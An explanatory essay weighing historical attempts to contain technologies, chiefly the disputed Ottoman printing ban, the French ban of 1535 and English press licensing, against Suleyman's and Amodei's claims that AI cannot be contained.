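# Whether technologies such as printing and the loom were ever contained, and what that implies for governing AI

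## What would it mean to contain a technology, and who says it cannot be done?

Technological containment is the attempt to stop people from building a technology, spreading it, or using it in certain ways. Monarchs, churches, guilds and modern states have tried to contain inventions as different as the printing press, the knitting machine and the atomic bomb. This history has become topical because some people want to restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and a common reply is that attempts to contain technologies have nearly always failed. The best-known version of that reply is in *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft's AI division. The book's first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and its second-to-last is titled "Containment Must Be Possible".

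### Suleyman's argument

The argument that technology cannot be contained starts from a supposed law of history. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that almost every foundational technology "gets cheaper and easier to use, and ultimately it proliferates, far and wide". Suleyman drops the "almost" in his essay *Containment for AI* (2024), where he also gives numbers. In the 1440s Gutenberg's press at Mainz was the only one in Europe, and 50 years later the continent had about 1,000. Carl Benz invented the first practical automobile in 1885 and had sold only 69 cars eight years later, but a century or so after that the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. These figures show how fast a technology can spread when people want it, but not that attempts to stop it would have failed. The argument therefore depends mainly on the cases where somebody did try.

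Suleyman lists past attempts to contain technologies, none of which, by his account, worked in the long run. SuperSummary's *The Coming Wave*, a study guide to his book, mentions Elizabeth I's attempt to hold back knitting machines and an Ottoman ban on printing, though the details of the Ottoman story are disputed. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment* adds the crossbow, the flying shuttle (a device that sped up weaving), and resistance to foreign technology in Tokugawa Japan and in China under the Qianlong emperor. A reviewer for the Raspberry Pi Official Magazine called Suleyman's examples cherry-picked, and a handful of failures chosen to illustrate a law cannot show how often the law holds.

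Suleyman allows one exception, nuclear weapons. No one has used them in war since 1945, and arsenals are well below their 1980s peak. But he calls them "a very partial and uneasy exception" because states still deploy thousands of warheads, new states keep trying to acquire them, and there have been many accidents and close calls.

The remaining steps concern AI itself. Set out in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

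1. Nearly every foundational technology has become cheap and spread widely, and attempts to prevent this have failed in the long run. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception.
2. AI is a technology of this kind, and harder to contain than its predecessors. It has uses almost everywhere, it improves very fast, it lets small groups do disproportionate damage, and it increasingly acts without a human operator.
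3. States and companies have too much to gain from AI to give it up. They compete for power and for profit, and an open research culture spreads the results.
4. Nobody at present has a workable plan for controlling it.
5. So containing AI does not look possible (from 1 to 4).
6. Uncontained AI could bring catastrophe. Going without it is also dangerous, because stagnant societies tend to collapse, and policing it through total surveillance would be a disaster of another kind.
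7. So people must find a way to contain AI anyway (from 6).

Premises 1 to 3 amount to the claim that people will inevitably build and spread a sufficiently useful technology, whatever anyone decides. Suleyman hedges this claim by calling his law "seemingly" immutable and containment impossible "on the face of it", and he says he would like nothing more than for someone to prove him wrong.

Read strictly, 5 and 7 contradict each other. In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs observe that three-quarters of the book is devoted to the "not possible" thesis, and they find many of the proposals for escaping it naive. The book is therefore much better at arguing for 5 than at showing how anyone could achieve 7. A more charitable reading is that 5 describes where things are heading by default and 7 sets a task. The history then matters a good deal, because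 the task is probably hopeless if premise 1 holds with no real exceptions, but if containment has worked under identifiable conditions, people can try to recreate them.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for AI is simple, mostly data and raw computation, so if one company holds back, others will get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies holds back, authoritarian countries will carry on, and nobody has a means of making them stop. This argument uses very little history. It rests on premise 3, about incentives, so a corrected account of Ottoman printing would not refute it. Evidence that rival states have sometimes held back together would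 be a more serious objection.

Both men build the technology that they describe as unstoppable, and Suleyman admits to bias about how much it matters, though they may still be right. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) takes from Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen the point that such a belief has effects whether or not it is true. For example, a government that thinks containment always fails has no reason to attempt it.

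### Degrees of containment

Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, an excerpt from the book, defines containment as the ability to control or limit technologies and, "if need be, close down" any of them, whether still in development or already in public use. This definition is wide enough to include an aviation regulator's power to ground an unsafe aeroplane. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), an interview from the week of the book's launch, Suleyman himself cited today's "unbelievably safe" aircraft as an example of successful containment through strict licensing. Yet the book also lists planes among the technologies that followed its law of spread. Both claims are right, because an attempt to keep aircraft rare would have failed, but the rules on who may fly them and what condition they must be in have worked well.

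People use "containment" to describe several outcomes. In one, nobody ever builds the technology. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built, as Matthijs Maas recounts in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). In another, the technology exists but few have it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while virtually every other invention of the 1940s has spread worldwide, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. In a third, the technology spreads but people accept limits on its use, as with aircraft. Even for weapons, limits on use and limits on spread have separate histories. According to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), the arrival of the atomic bomb began the era in which states tried to regulate the spread of technologies in peacetime,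 and not only their use in war.

The last outcome is delay, meaning the time a restriction adds between when people could adopt a technology and when they do. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, but Maas attributes this to nobody having noticed the opportunity, so the wait is not evidence about containment. He also reports that the English neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. I'm less sure how to classify that case, because the belief in a ban had the same effect as a ban.

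Suleyman is also least consistent when he judges delay. He counts the Ottoman case as a failure because Istanbul got a sanctioned press about three hundred years later. Yet one of his ten steps toward containment is to slow AI at its chokepoints, the inputs that few suppliers control and that the technology cannot do without. His reason, in a line that Mitcham and Fuchs quote, is that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable". The value of a delay depends on what people need the time for, but if a few years are worth having for AI, a delay of three centuries cannot be a plain failure for printing.

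He has also raised his standard. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he writes that people will have to contain self-improving AI "constantly, in perpetuity", with every laboratory, start-up and government taking part. No case on his list, including nuclear weapons, comes close to meeting that standard.

A ban is an official prohibition on making, owning or using a technology. People show restraint when they could build or use a technology but decide not to, whether or not a law requires it. Either can occur without the other, since everyone may ignore a ruler's ban, and engineers may drop a project that nobody has forbidden.

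### Why people restrict technologies

According to Suleyman, Elizabeth I opposed the knitting machine because it threatened the livelihoods of the knitting guilds. Other restrictions protect authority. Suleyman calls Gutenberg's press the greatest threat to the Catholic Church since its establishment, which would be reason enough for a church to want control of it. Still others, such as aircraft licensing and nuclear treaties, aim mainly to prevent physical harm.

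Restrictions meant to protect livelihoods, a ruler's authority or physical safety can be expected to have different results. A ban that protects livelihoods makes buyers pay more so that existing producers can keep their trade. Buyers gain by evading it, and a neighbouring country gains by admitting the machine and underselling everyone else. A ruler who fears for his authority can allow the press and censor what it prints, so the absence of a ban need not mean that he gave up trying to control it. When the danger is physical harm, the people able to build the technology may be among those it would kill, which gives even enemies a reason to agree on limits. But a weapon's destructive power also makes it worth having, so each side has a reason to cheat, and agreement depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to a restriction.

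Most of Suleyman's examples of failed containment involve threats to livelihoods or authority, though the crossbow, a weapon, is an exception. His one partial success involves physical harm. If the motive for containing a technology makes a large difference to the outcome, counting all the cases together will mislead. AI raises all three concerns. Suleyman has warned technology executives about displaced workers with pitchforks, and he also writes about weakened states and engineered pandemics. The right precedent for a restriction on AI therefore depends on which danger it addresses.

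It is also hard for outsiders to tell why a project was abandoned. Maas finds that many ended because of cost, institutional infighting or diplomatic haggling, and that only a few appear to have ended because of concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure. A weapon that its sponsors dropped because it was too expensive counts as an unbuilt technology, but it is weak evidence that anyone can contain a cheap one.

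### What "restricting AI" could cover

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts while training on large amounts of data. Compute is the processing power that specialised chips supply to train and run these models. Suleyman says the computation used for training grew a billionfold in a decade. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* attributes recent progress to compute, better algorithms and larger datasets. Many proposals for restricting AI start with chips because they are physical goods that customs officers can stop at a border, while algorithms and data can travel as files.

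A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. That level keeps rising, so a rule that names a fixed level of capability will soon cover ordinary models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and its maker cannot recall it. Misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace, according to the international expert report summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Once a developer has released a model's weights, preventing its spread is no longer realistic, and the main remaining option is to limit its use.

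The mildest restrictions apply to particular uses. Suleyman told Axios that he would keep AI out of election campaigns. Other restrictions put conditions on developers, through government licences or the companies' own promises. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks, which describe the tests and precautions they intend to adopt as models improve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). States use export controls to limit a technology's spread by stopping goods, knowledge or skilled people from reaching foreigners. The strictest restriction is a halt on development, either a moratorium (an agreed temporary stop, usually pending evidence of safety) or a permanent ban. Any of these can be national or international, and Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood (2025), in their review of *The Coming Wave*, argue that no state should expect to contain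 AI alone.

The two leading sceptics favour much of this. Amodei wants regulation at home, and he wants to deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies for a few years so that democracies can use the lead to build more carefully. Suleyman wants licensing, audits and treaties. He has even said that Microsoft will stop developing any system that might escape human control (*Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), which is hard to reconcile with premise 3. But both doubt that anyone could bring about a general halt.

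Others think a halt is possible, or at least worth attempting. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues for banning superintelligent AI, and the researcher Katja Grace has answered the standard arguments that slowing AI is futile. Sceptics of a halt favour the writer Kevin Kelly's survey of past prohibitions. Maas argues that people underrate restraint because technologies that were never built remain obscure, though he concedes that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long delay before any profitable use.

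## Did the Ottoman sultans ban printing?

Historians have looked for a ban on printing in the Ottoman Empire, which ruled Anatolia, the Balkans and much of the Middle East from Istanbul, but have not found one. The ban is still the best-known story of a government forbidding a technology, and Suleyman counts it among the failures of containment. In the usual version, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing on pain of death in the 1480s, a generation after Gutenberg, his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and the empire's Muslims did without the press until a later sultan licensed one in Istanbul in 1727.

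Accounts of an Ottoman ban on printing mix up three different restrictions. There is poor evidence that the sultans banned reading printed books, mixed evidence that they banned setting up presses, and good evidence that they regulated what a licensed press could print.

### The decrees of 1483 and 1515

Kathryn Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the story of a ban back through earlier historians to a French book of 1584. Its author, the Franciscan priest André Thevet, wrote in a chapter on Gutenberg that Bayezid had forbidden the Turks in 1483 to use printed books, on pain of death, and that Selim had confirmed the order in 1515. Thevet named no source and was writing a century after the first decree. He had been to Istanbul, but according to Blair (2023), a historian who taught Schwartz, he knew no Arabic, and the real author of one of his travel books sued him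 for taking the credit.

The story also changed as people repeated it. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) found that the standard version among historians is that a 1485 decree banned printing Turkish in Arabic characters. Thevet's decree was about using printed books, and he did not limit it to a particular script. Blair argues that the story succeeded because it was useful to Europeans as an example of Eastern backwardness, and to nineteenth-century Ottoman and Arab historians as an example of religion holding back progress. In the twentieth century, the historian Bernard Lewis lent it his authority.

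Leber, in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* (2025), gives several facts that count against Thevet's account. In 1483, the year of the supposed first decree, a Florentine merchant brought Bayezid a printed geography book as a diplomatic gift. Ten years later two Jewish brothers from Spain, David and Samuel ibn Nahmias, opened a press in Istanbul, apparently without needing anyone's permission. They blessed Bayezid by name in the closing lines of their first book. By 1515 Jewish printers were also working in Salonica. In 1588 Sultan Murad III ordered his officials to protect two Italian merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because people had been breaking open their shipments and taking the books for little or no payment.

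These facts rule out a general ban on printing in 1493 and a ban on reading printed Arabic in 1588. They are weaker evidence against a narrower ban. Thevet wrote about "the Turks", and Jews printing Hebrew would not have broken a rule that applied only to Muslims. Murad's order protected imports, so he could still have refused to let anyone print the same books locally, and he issued it 68 years after Selim's death.

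Nobody has found the text of either decree, but this alone proves little. Coşgel and colleagues report an objection, first made in 1916, that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. If that is right, a search there would find nothing even if Bayezid and Selim had banned printing. *Printing banned by Islam?*, a blog post by Pearse (2009), raises the same doubt. So the case against the decrees rests mainly on the weakness of the evidence for them, which comes from one unreliable writer who wrote a century later and cited no source.

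The lack of documents is stronger evidence against a ban after 1553. If a ban had stayed in force until 1727, officials would have had reasons to cite it, renew it or grant exemptions from it. Historians have found no document that does any of these things, although they have found others about printing. In 1701 the government closed an Armenian press in Istanbul for spreading Catholic propaganda. It left the other Armenian presses alone, and its stated reason was custom rather than an exemption from a ban. According to the order, Armenians had been printing books "since ancient times" (quoted in Sabev (2025), *The Müteferrika Press*).

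Pearse adds that a sultan's decree lasted only for his own reign. If so, even a real ban by Selim would have expired in 1520 unless his successors renewed it, and Thevet mentions no renewal. Thevet's account, even if entirely true, would therefore not explain the two centuries that followed.

### Was there a rule against Arabic type?

The evidence is better for a narrower restriction, on printing in the Arabic script, which was used for the Qur'an and, at the time, for Turkish. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was in Istanbul in the late 1540s, wrote that Jewish printers there were not allowed to print in Turkish or Arabic. The Czech traveller Kryštof Harant wrote the same half a century later. Leber distrusts both because they also wrote that these printers produced books in Latin and Greek, and she finds no evidence that Jews there printed in anything except Hebrew characters in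 the sixteenth century. Even a Greek translation of the Torah from 1547 used Hebrew letters. Harant may also have been repeating what he read in Belon.

A letter that Sabev cites is harder to dismiss. In 1634 the Jewish book collector Jacob Roman planned to revive printing in Istanbul with a work in Hebrew, Arabic and Latin. He wrote that he would have to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters, since nobody printed in Arabic type in those lands "because the Turks do not want it". Roman had a practical reason to find out what was allowed, and he changed his plans because of what he learned.

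Count Luigi Marsigli is the main witness against the claim of a ban. He spent years among the Ottomans from about 1680, some of them as a prisoner of war, and he spoke the language. He denied that printing was prohibited, though he said people commonly believed it was. Schwartz and Blair both rightly use him as evidence against a ban, but his explanation describes something close to one. He wrote that the Turks did not want to take away the living of Istanbul's copyists, whom he put at 90,000, and that they had told this to Christians and Jews who offered to introduce printing and were apparently refused.

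Pearse concludes that there was "a ban in practical effect". This seems too strong, because it would require that people kept asking and the authorities kept refusing, and there is little evidence of either. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* lists several stories of such refusals, including two in which officials threw a foreigner's printing equipment into the sea, and judges them unverifiable. The sources show at most that non-Muslims in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Istanbul understood Arabic type to be off limits. No surviving document shows a Muslim applying for a press before the 1720s and being turned down, although an Austrian writer reported in 1747 that a plan under Mehmed IV (1648–1687) had failed because scribes and scholars opposed it.

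The understanding, whatever it was, had loosened by 1700. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (Sabev, 2025) examines poll-tax receipts from the 1690s that were printed in Arabic script from carved blocks. The government had reformed the tax in 1691 and may have ordered the receipts, perhaps from a Jewish or Armenian press, or they may be forgeries. If they are official, the state was printing in Arabic script a generation before it licensed anyone else to, but if they are forged, they show only that someone had the skill, not what the policy was. From 1706 to 1711 a Christian bishop, Athanasios Dabbās, printed Arabic religious books at Aleppo, inside the empire.

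### The press of 1727

İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam from Transylvania who had made a career at court, finally set up a Turkish press. Around 1719 he printed a map of the Sea of Marmara from a woodblock, with no known licence. In 1726 he wrote a treatise on the benefits of printing, and he and his partner Said Efendi, who had been on an embassy to Paris, asked Sultan Ahmed III for permission to print books. Sixteen senior religious officials endorsed the treatise in writing. The chief jurisconsult, the empire's highest religious authority, ruled that printing was lawful if educated men checked the proofs.

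Ahmed's decree of 1727 allowed dictionaries and works on history, medicine, astronomy, geography, travel and logic. It excluded religious law, commentary on the Qur'an, the traditions of the Prophet, and theology. Three judges and the head of a Sufi lodge were to supervise the proofreading. This was both censorship of what could be printed and a limit on the use of the press. But the decree presents the exclusion as part of the two partners' own request. They may have known that permission for religious books would be refused, or never wanted to print them. Sabev leaves the question open.

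The press produced little. Between 1729 and 1742 Müteferrika printed seventeen works in about 12,500 copies, or about 735 of each. After his death two former judges took over the business, reprinted one dictionary and gave up. In the 1780s an official, Raşid Efendi, bought the old equipment and printed two chronicles and a grammar. The books did not sell, and he agreed to print more only if the state paid. Coşgel and colleagues count 33 books for the whole eighteenth century, while Jewish printers had published about 280 titles in Istanbul in the sixteenth. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century.

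### Why did it start so late?

In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz argues that asking why the Ottomans did not print treats the European path as the normal one. Her warning is fair, but people who want to know whether restrictions work still need to know whether one kept the Ottomans from printing. Historians offer four main explanations.

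One explanation is that few people wanted printed books. The Medici press in Rome printed Arabic editions of Avicenna's medicine, al-Idrisi's geography and Euclid's geometry in the 1590s, partly for the Ottoman market. An eighteenth-century inventory still lists 3,906 unsold copies of the three. The French scholar Antoine Galland saw the Avicenna in an Istanbul bookshop in the 1670s. It had gone unsold for a long time, even though it was priced far below the manuscripts, which did sell. Literacy was also low, perhaps 2 to 3 percent even around 1800.

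The second explanation is that manuscripts already met readers' needs. Scholars and students copied books as part of their work, endowed libraries lent them, and much teaching was oral. Readers also cared how a page looked. Pektaş (2015) argues in *The Beginnings of Printing in the Ottoman Capital* that European printers failed with Ottoman readers because they overlooked how much refined handwriting mattered. The printers' Arabic was also full of mistakes, which offended readers far more in a Qur'an than in a medical book.

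Third, Marsigli blamed the scribes. Copyists certainly stood to lose from printing. But Parisian scribes opposed it too, and Coşgel and colleagues say they delayed it by only about 20 years. The threat to their trade can explain why scribes objected, but not why their objection would succeed for two centuries in Istanbul and fail within a generation in Paris, unless the ruler had his own reason to listen.

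The fourth explanation gives such a reason, which is that the sultan depended on religious scholars whom printing would have weakened. It is covered separately below because it is the only one of the four with a formal model.

Demand and religion are harder to separate than the list suggests, because the books that sold in the sixteenth century were religious. Jewish and Armenian presses depended mostly on prayer books and scripture, as did the trade in imported Greek books. Leber therefore asks what a Muslim press of that period would have printed. If readers or rulers thought it wrong to print sacred texts, the remaining market was a small elite interested in geography and medicine. Müteferrika's poor sales are also an unfair test of demand, because he could not offer the religious books that other communities' printers relied on.

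The later record suggests, though, that the exclusion of Islamic subjects was only part of his problem. The government lifted it in 1802, but printing grew quickly only after about 1831, when the state began issuing a newspaper and then school books. In the following decade Ottoman presses published 278 books, and only 60 were on religion.

### The ruler's choice as a calculation

In a paper revised in 2012, the economists Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin point out that the Ottomans were not hostile to new technology in general. The Ottomans took up firearms within decades, and by the mid-sixteenth century most janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, carried them. General conservatism therefore cannot explain why the Ottomans did without the press.

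They argue that printing threatened the sultan's ability to collect taxes. A ruler who seems legitimate can collect more, because people resist less. In the Ottoman Empire, religious scholars provided much of that legitimacy. They preached the Friday sermon in the sultan's name, and they controlled learning, which passed from teacher to student by word of mouth. Printing would have let people learn from books instead. The economy would have grown, but the scholars would have lost influence, so the sultan might have collected a smaller share of a larger total.

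The formula is

R = B · θ · exp(γθ)

R is the ruler's revenue, and B is a baseline, the tax rate multiplied by what the economy produces with existing technology. θ is how much use of the new technology the ruler permits, from 1 (none) up to some maximum (the most productive use). γ is the technology's effect on legitimacy, positive if the technology strengthens it and negative if it undermines it. The factor θ represents the growth of the economy, and exp(γθ) represents the growth or decline of the ruler's share of it.

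The slope of R with respect to θ is B · exp(γθ) · (1 + γθ). When γ is negative, this is positive until θ reaches −1/γ and negative afterwards, so revenue peaks there. What the ruler does depends on where that peak falls. Suppose that B is 100 and the maximum θ is 3:

| Effect on legitimacy (γ) | Revenue at θ = 1 | Revenue at θ = 2 | Revenue at θ = 3 | Ruler's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
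| −0.2 | 82 | 134 | 165 | Permit everything |
| −0.5 | 61 | 74 | 67 | Restrict to θ = 2 |
| −1.2 | 30 | 18 | 8 | Suppress |

In the first row, the peak would be at θ = 5, above the maximum of 3, so the ruler gains from every extra use. In the second, it is at 2, so he allows some uses and forbids the rest. In the third, it is at 0.83, below the value for no use, so he loses money from any printing. With that maximum, the policy changes at γ = −1/3 and γ = −1.

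The figures can be compared only within a row, because the formula makes revenue depend on γ even when θ is 1. That dependence comes from the algebra, since a technology that nobody uses should not affect anyone's legitimacy. Rescaling every row to start at 100 would not change the ruler's choices.

Enforcement also has a cost, which the economists subtract from R. They think it was low for the Ottomans, because an official can tell Arabic type from Hebrew at a glance, whereas enforcing a ban on particular titles means reading them. It was higher in Europe, where a printer could move to the next state. European rulers also relied less on the Church for legitimacy by then.

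On this account, γ was strongly negative for printing in 1500 and positive for guns. By the 1720s, γ for printing had moved closer to zero. The top of the religious hierarchy had become a closed aristocracy, in which eleven families supplied half of the 58 chief jurisconsults between 1708 and 1839, and it had lost standing with ordinary people. The sultans now relied more on local notables, who collected taxes and had nothing to fear from books. The sultan had therefore moved from the bottom row of the table to the middle one, where the best policy is a partial licence. A licence that excluded religious books fits that policy quite well.

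### Does the model need a ban?

The economists themselves doubt that the decree of 1485 existed, but they argue that some severe restriction was in place. In his decree of 1727, Ahmed promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden", which they take to imply that something had been hiding it. They also note that every printed book in Arabic script they know of in the empire before the eighteenth century came from abroad.

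Neither reason is strong. The bride is a figure of speech in a very ornate document, and it would suit a technique that no Muslim had yet tried just as well as one that sultans had forbidden. The decree, which Pearse reprints in translation, does not mention an earlier ban. Weak demand would also explain the missing books.

The model requires a ruler who made a choice, but not a written decree. An informal refusal of the kind Marsigli described would be enough, and so would a general expectation of refusal, since then nobody would bother to ask. But if nobody with money wanted a Turkish press before the 1720s, then lack of demand kept θ at 1, and the sultan's revenue had nothing to do with it. The economists reply that demand must have been high enough to support an industry from the beginning. They point to Europe, where Bibles sold in huge numbers despite low literacy, and to the growth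 of Ottoman printing in the nineteenth century. But it is far from clear that Ottoman Muslims wanted printed Qur'ans the way Europeans wanted printed Bibles. In the 1530s two Venetian printers produced a Qur'an for export, and Ottoman officials probably destroyed the copies because of the errors.

Another problem is that nobody can measure γ. The economists infer it from the history of the religious hierarchy, which changed before 1727, but other things changed too. The sultan sent an embassy to Paris in 1720, and a man who understood printing happened to be at court. Müteferrika himself wrote that Ottoman statesmen had often considered a press and had lacked only people who knew the craft. We cannot tell these causes apart because there is only one change of policy to explain.

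The model does not depend on the famous ban, but without it the model offers only a possible explanation of a choice that the sultans may never have faced before the 1720s. It better explains what they decided once someone asked for permission to print.

### What the case can be cited for

There is no good evidence that the Ottoman sultans banned printing, so the case does not show that a ban failed or that one worked for 240 years. Presses were running in Istanbul from 1493 and Arabic type existed in Italy by 1514, so a Turkish press was technically possible for a little over two centuries before anyone opened one. Official or informal refusal could account for most of that time or almost none of it, so we cannot say how long it delayed printing in Turkish.

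The Ottoman case is much better evidence about controlling how a technology is used than about keeping it out. Ottoman governments allowed printing but kept Islamic religious books off the licensed Turkish press from 1727 to 1802. The first officially approved printed Qur'an did not appear until 1874, and it was made on a lithographic press, which could imitate handwriting. Unlicensed copies seem to have circulated earlier despite these controls, since an official document of 1872 orders their confiscation. The scholars whose authority was at stake helped run the system, first as proofreaders and later as managers of the press, which probably helped it last.

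The Ottoman case also counts against the idea that a useful technology always spreads quickly. Muslims in Istanbul lived alongside working presses for more than two hundred years and mostly went on copying by hand. But if they did so because they were content with manuscripts, the case is a poor guide to restricting a technology that people are eager to have.

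## Did European rulers and churches control the printing press?

Western Europeans wanted printed books from the start, so their history is a better test than the Ottoman one of how restrictions affect a technology people want. Some rulers and churches tried to limit the spread of the press by forbidding it or capping the number of presses. Others tried to limit its use by censoring what printers published. Nobody managed to ban the press, but England kept presses scarce for most of a century, and Catholic censors made it much harder to print many authors' works.

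### How presses spread

In 1462 soldiers sacked Mainz, the home of Gutenberg's press, and workers left the city's leading printing house. EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, counts this among the reasons that printing spread. The first press outside the German-speaking lands opened at Subiaco, near Rome, in 1465. Venice had one by 1469 and Paris by 1470. Within several decades, according to Brewminate, printing had reached more than 200 cities in a dozen countries. Estimates of the presses' output before 1500 range from eight million to over twenty million items, and *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* notes that the margin of error may be larger than the estimate itself.

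No single authority could have stopped the spread of printing, because printers could move, and the self-governing cities of Germany and Italy were as likely to have a press as Paris or Rome, according to a history textbook from CCCOnline. The Church had little direct control over the trade. Religious communities ran only about twenty workshops, and most printers were laymen (*Learning from Early Printed Books*, History of Knowledge, 2019). When popes began to act, they targeted books rather than presses. *Freedom of the Press* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021), an economic study of Catholic censorship, traces this to measures such as one of 1479, when Sixtus IV authorised the University of Cologne to punish people who printed or sold heretical works.

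### Did Parisian scribes delay the press?

Coşgel and colleagues make the common claim that the scribes of Paris delayed printing there by twenty years. Daniel Updike writes in *Printing Types*, a history of typography reproduced by C82, that the scribes were strong enough to prevent a Paris press "for fully twenty years after the invention of printing".

The dates do not support the claim that scribes delayed printing in Paris by twenty years. Paris got its first press in 1470, twenty years after Gutenberg's invention, but for the first fifteen of those years no city outside the German-speaking lands had one. Subiaco had a press only five years before Paris, and Venice only one year before. If the scribes caused any delay, it was probably five years at most.

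The press also came to Paris by invitation, when two scholars at the Sorbonne, Guillaume Fichet and Johann Heynlin, brought in three German printers and gave them room in the college. The university supervised the Paris book trade, including the scribes, so it is hard to believe that the trade's authorities were holding printing back. It is also unclear whether scribes were short of work, since the output of handwritten books rose considerably in the first years of printing, according to History of Information. Some copyists certainly fought the printers, as Updike reports from an earlier French historian, but that does not show that the copyists delayed printing.

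### The French ban of 1535

On 13 January 1535, King Francis I tried to end printing in France by forbidding it on pain of hanging. Three months earlier, on the morning of 18 October 1534, Parisians had found posters attacking the Catholic mass on walls across the city, and someone had fixed a copy to the door of the king's bedchamber at Amboise. The theologians of the Sorbonne had asked him for such a law eighteen months before the ban, according to CCEL's *Melanchthon's Attempt at Conciliation, and the Year of the Placards*.

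The ban lasted about six weeks. The Parlement of Paris, the court that registered royal edicts, declined to register it, and on 23 February Francis gave way to his courtiers and suspended it. He planned instead to choose twelve printers from a list of 24 that the Parlement was to supply, and to give them the sole right to print, in Paris only, and only books that the authorities had approved. Every press was supposed to stay idle until he chose the twelve, so the second order formally eased the ban but did not fully lift it. But nothing seems to have come of the plan, and French printers kept printing.

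No text survives of either the January edict or the supposed Ottoman decrees. But the evidence for the French ban is much better, because the order of 23 February survives and describes it.

Even if Francis's edict had lasted, it would not have stopped the posters, because it could not close the Swiss press that printed them. Officials were already watching the Paris presses closely, so the protesters had used a printer near Neuchâtel, and an apprentice of the king's apothecary had smuggled the copies into France.

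### How England kept presses scarce

England went further than France in controlling the press itself, and did so through the people who owned presses. In 1557 Mary I gave a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, binders and booksellers. Only its members, and a few others with royal permission, could print. In return for this monopoly, the Company enforced the Crown's controls, and its officers could search premises and seize illegal books. The Company also kept the register of who had the right to print each title, so its members had their own reason to hunt for secret presses, which might be printing pirated copies of their books.

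In 1586 the Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, limited the number of printing presses in England. Its decree confined printing to London, apart from one press each at Oxford and Cambridge. Owners had to register every press with the Stationers' Company, and nobody could set up a new one until the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London thought the number of printers had fallen far enough. A 1583 survey had counted 53 presses in London. The same two churchmen, or people they appointed, also had to approve most books before they were printed.

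Printers could evade control, but it was hard to keep doing so. In 1588 the Company's officers destroyed the press of Robert Waldegrave, a Puritan. He responded by printing the Marprelate tracts, which satirized the bishops, on a secret press that his friends moved between country houses. Less than a year after the first tract appeared, the authorities caught his successor at work near Manchester.

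A second Star Chamber decree, in 1637, named twenty master printers for London and allowed most of them two presses each. It also restricted suppliers by allowing only four people to cast type and requiring carpenters and smiths to tell the Company before they made a press or its ironwork. Type was a chokepoint because few people knew how to make it.

This system depended on a court that Parliament abolished in 1641. The London bookseller George Thomason began collecting the pamphlets that followed, and by 1661 he had about 22,000 items. The end of licensing does not explain all of this output, since the civil war gave people much to argue about, but the controls had probably been limiting what was published. Parliament soon introduced its own licensing rules, which John Milton attacked in *Areopagitica* (1644).

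The Licensing Act of 1662 restored most of the 1637 system under Charles II, including the limit of twenty master printers. London had about 60 printing houses at the time, and officials never enforced the limit strictly. The Act was temporary. It lapsed in 1679, came back in 1685, and ended for good in 1695, when the House of Commons declined to renew it.

The decision had little to do with principle. The Commons complained about the Company's monopoly, searches of private houses, and delays to imported books at customs. They also objected that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining the term. John Locke had argued against the Act partly because the monopoly made good editions of Latin authors expensive and hard to get. Many members expected to pass a replacement, but the session ended first, and later bills also failed. The government could still prosecute printers for seditious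 libel after publication.

Outside the civil war years, the law kept presses out of nearly all provincial towns from 1586 until it lapsed in 1695. Printers set up in Bristol that same year and in Shrewsbury and Exeter within a few years, and Norwich had a newspaper by 1701. Because Bristol got a press in the same year that the law allowed one, the cap was probably still keeping presses out at the end. Some provincial towns would not have supported a printer in 1600, so the law delayed printing there by less than the full 109 years.

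### What the Index did to banned authors

The Catholic Church concentrated on censorship. Paris issued the first formal index of prohibited books in 1544, and Louvain, Portugal, Venice and Spain followed by 1551, according to the University of Notre Dame. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559. It condemned about a thousand writings, more than half of which contained nothing against religion but were banned because their authors had left the Church. Censors let some books survive with changes. Not Even Past describes scientific works in which readers kept the text but used pen and ink to scramble the names of Protestant authors, such as the naturalist Conrad Gesner.

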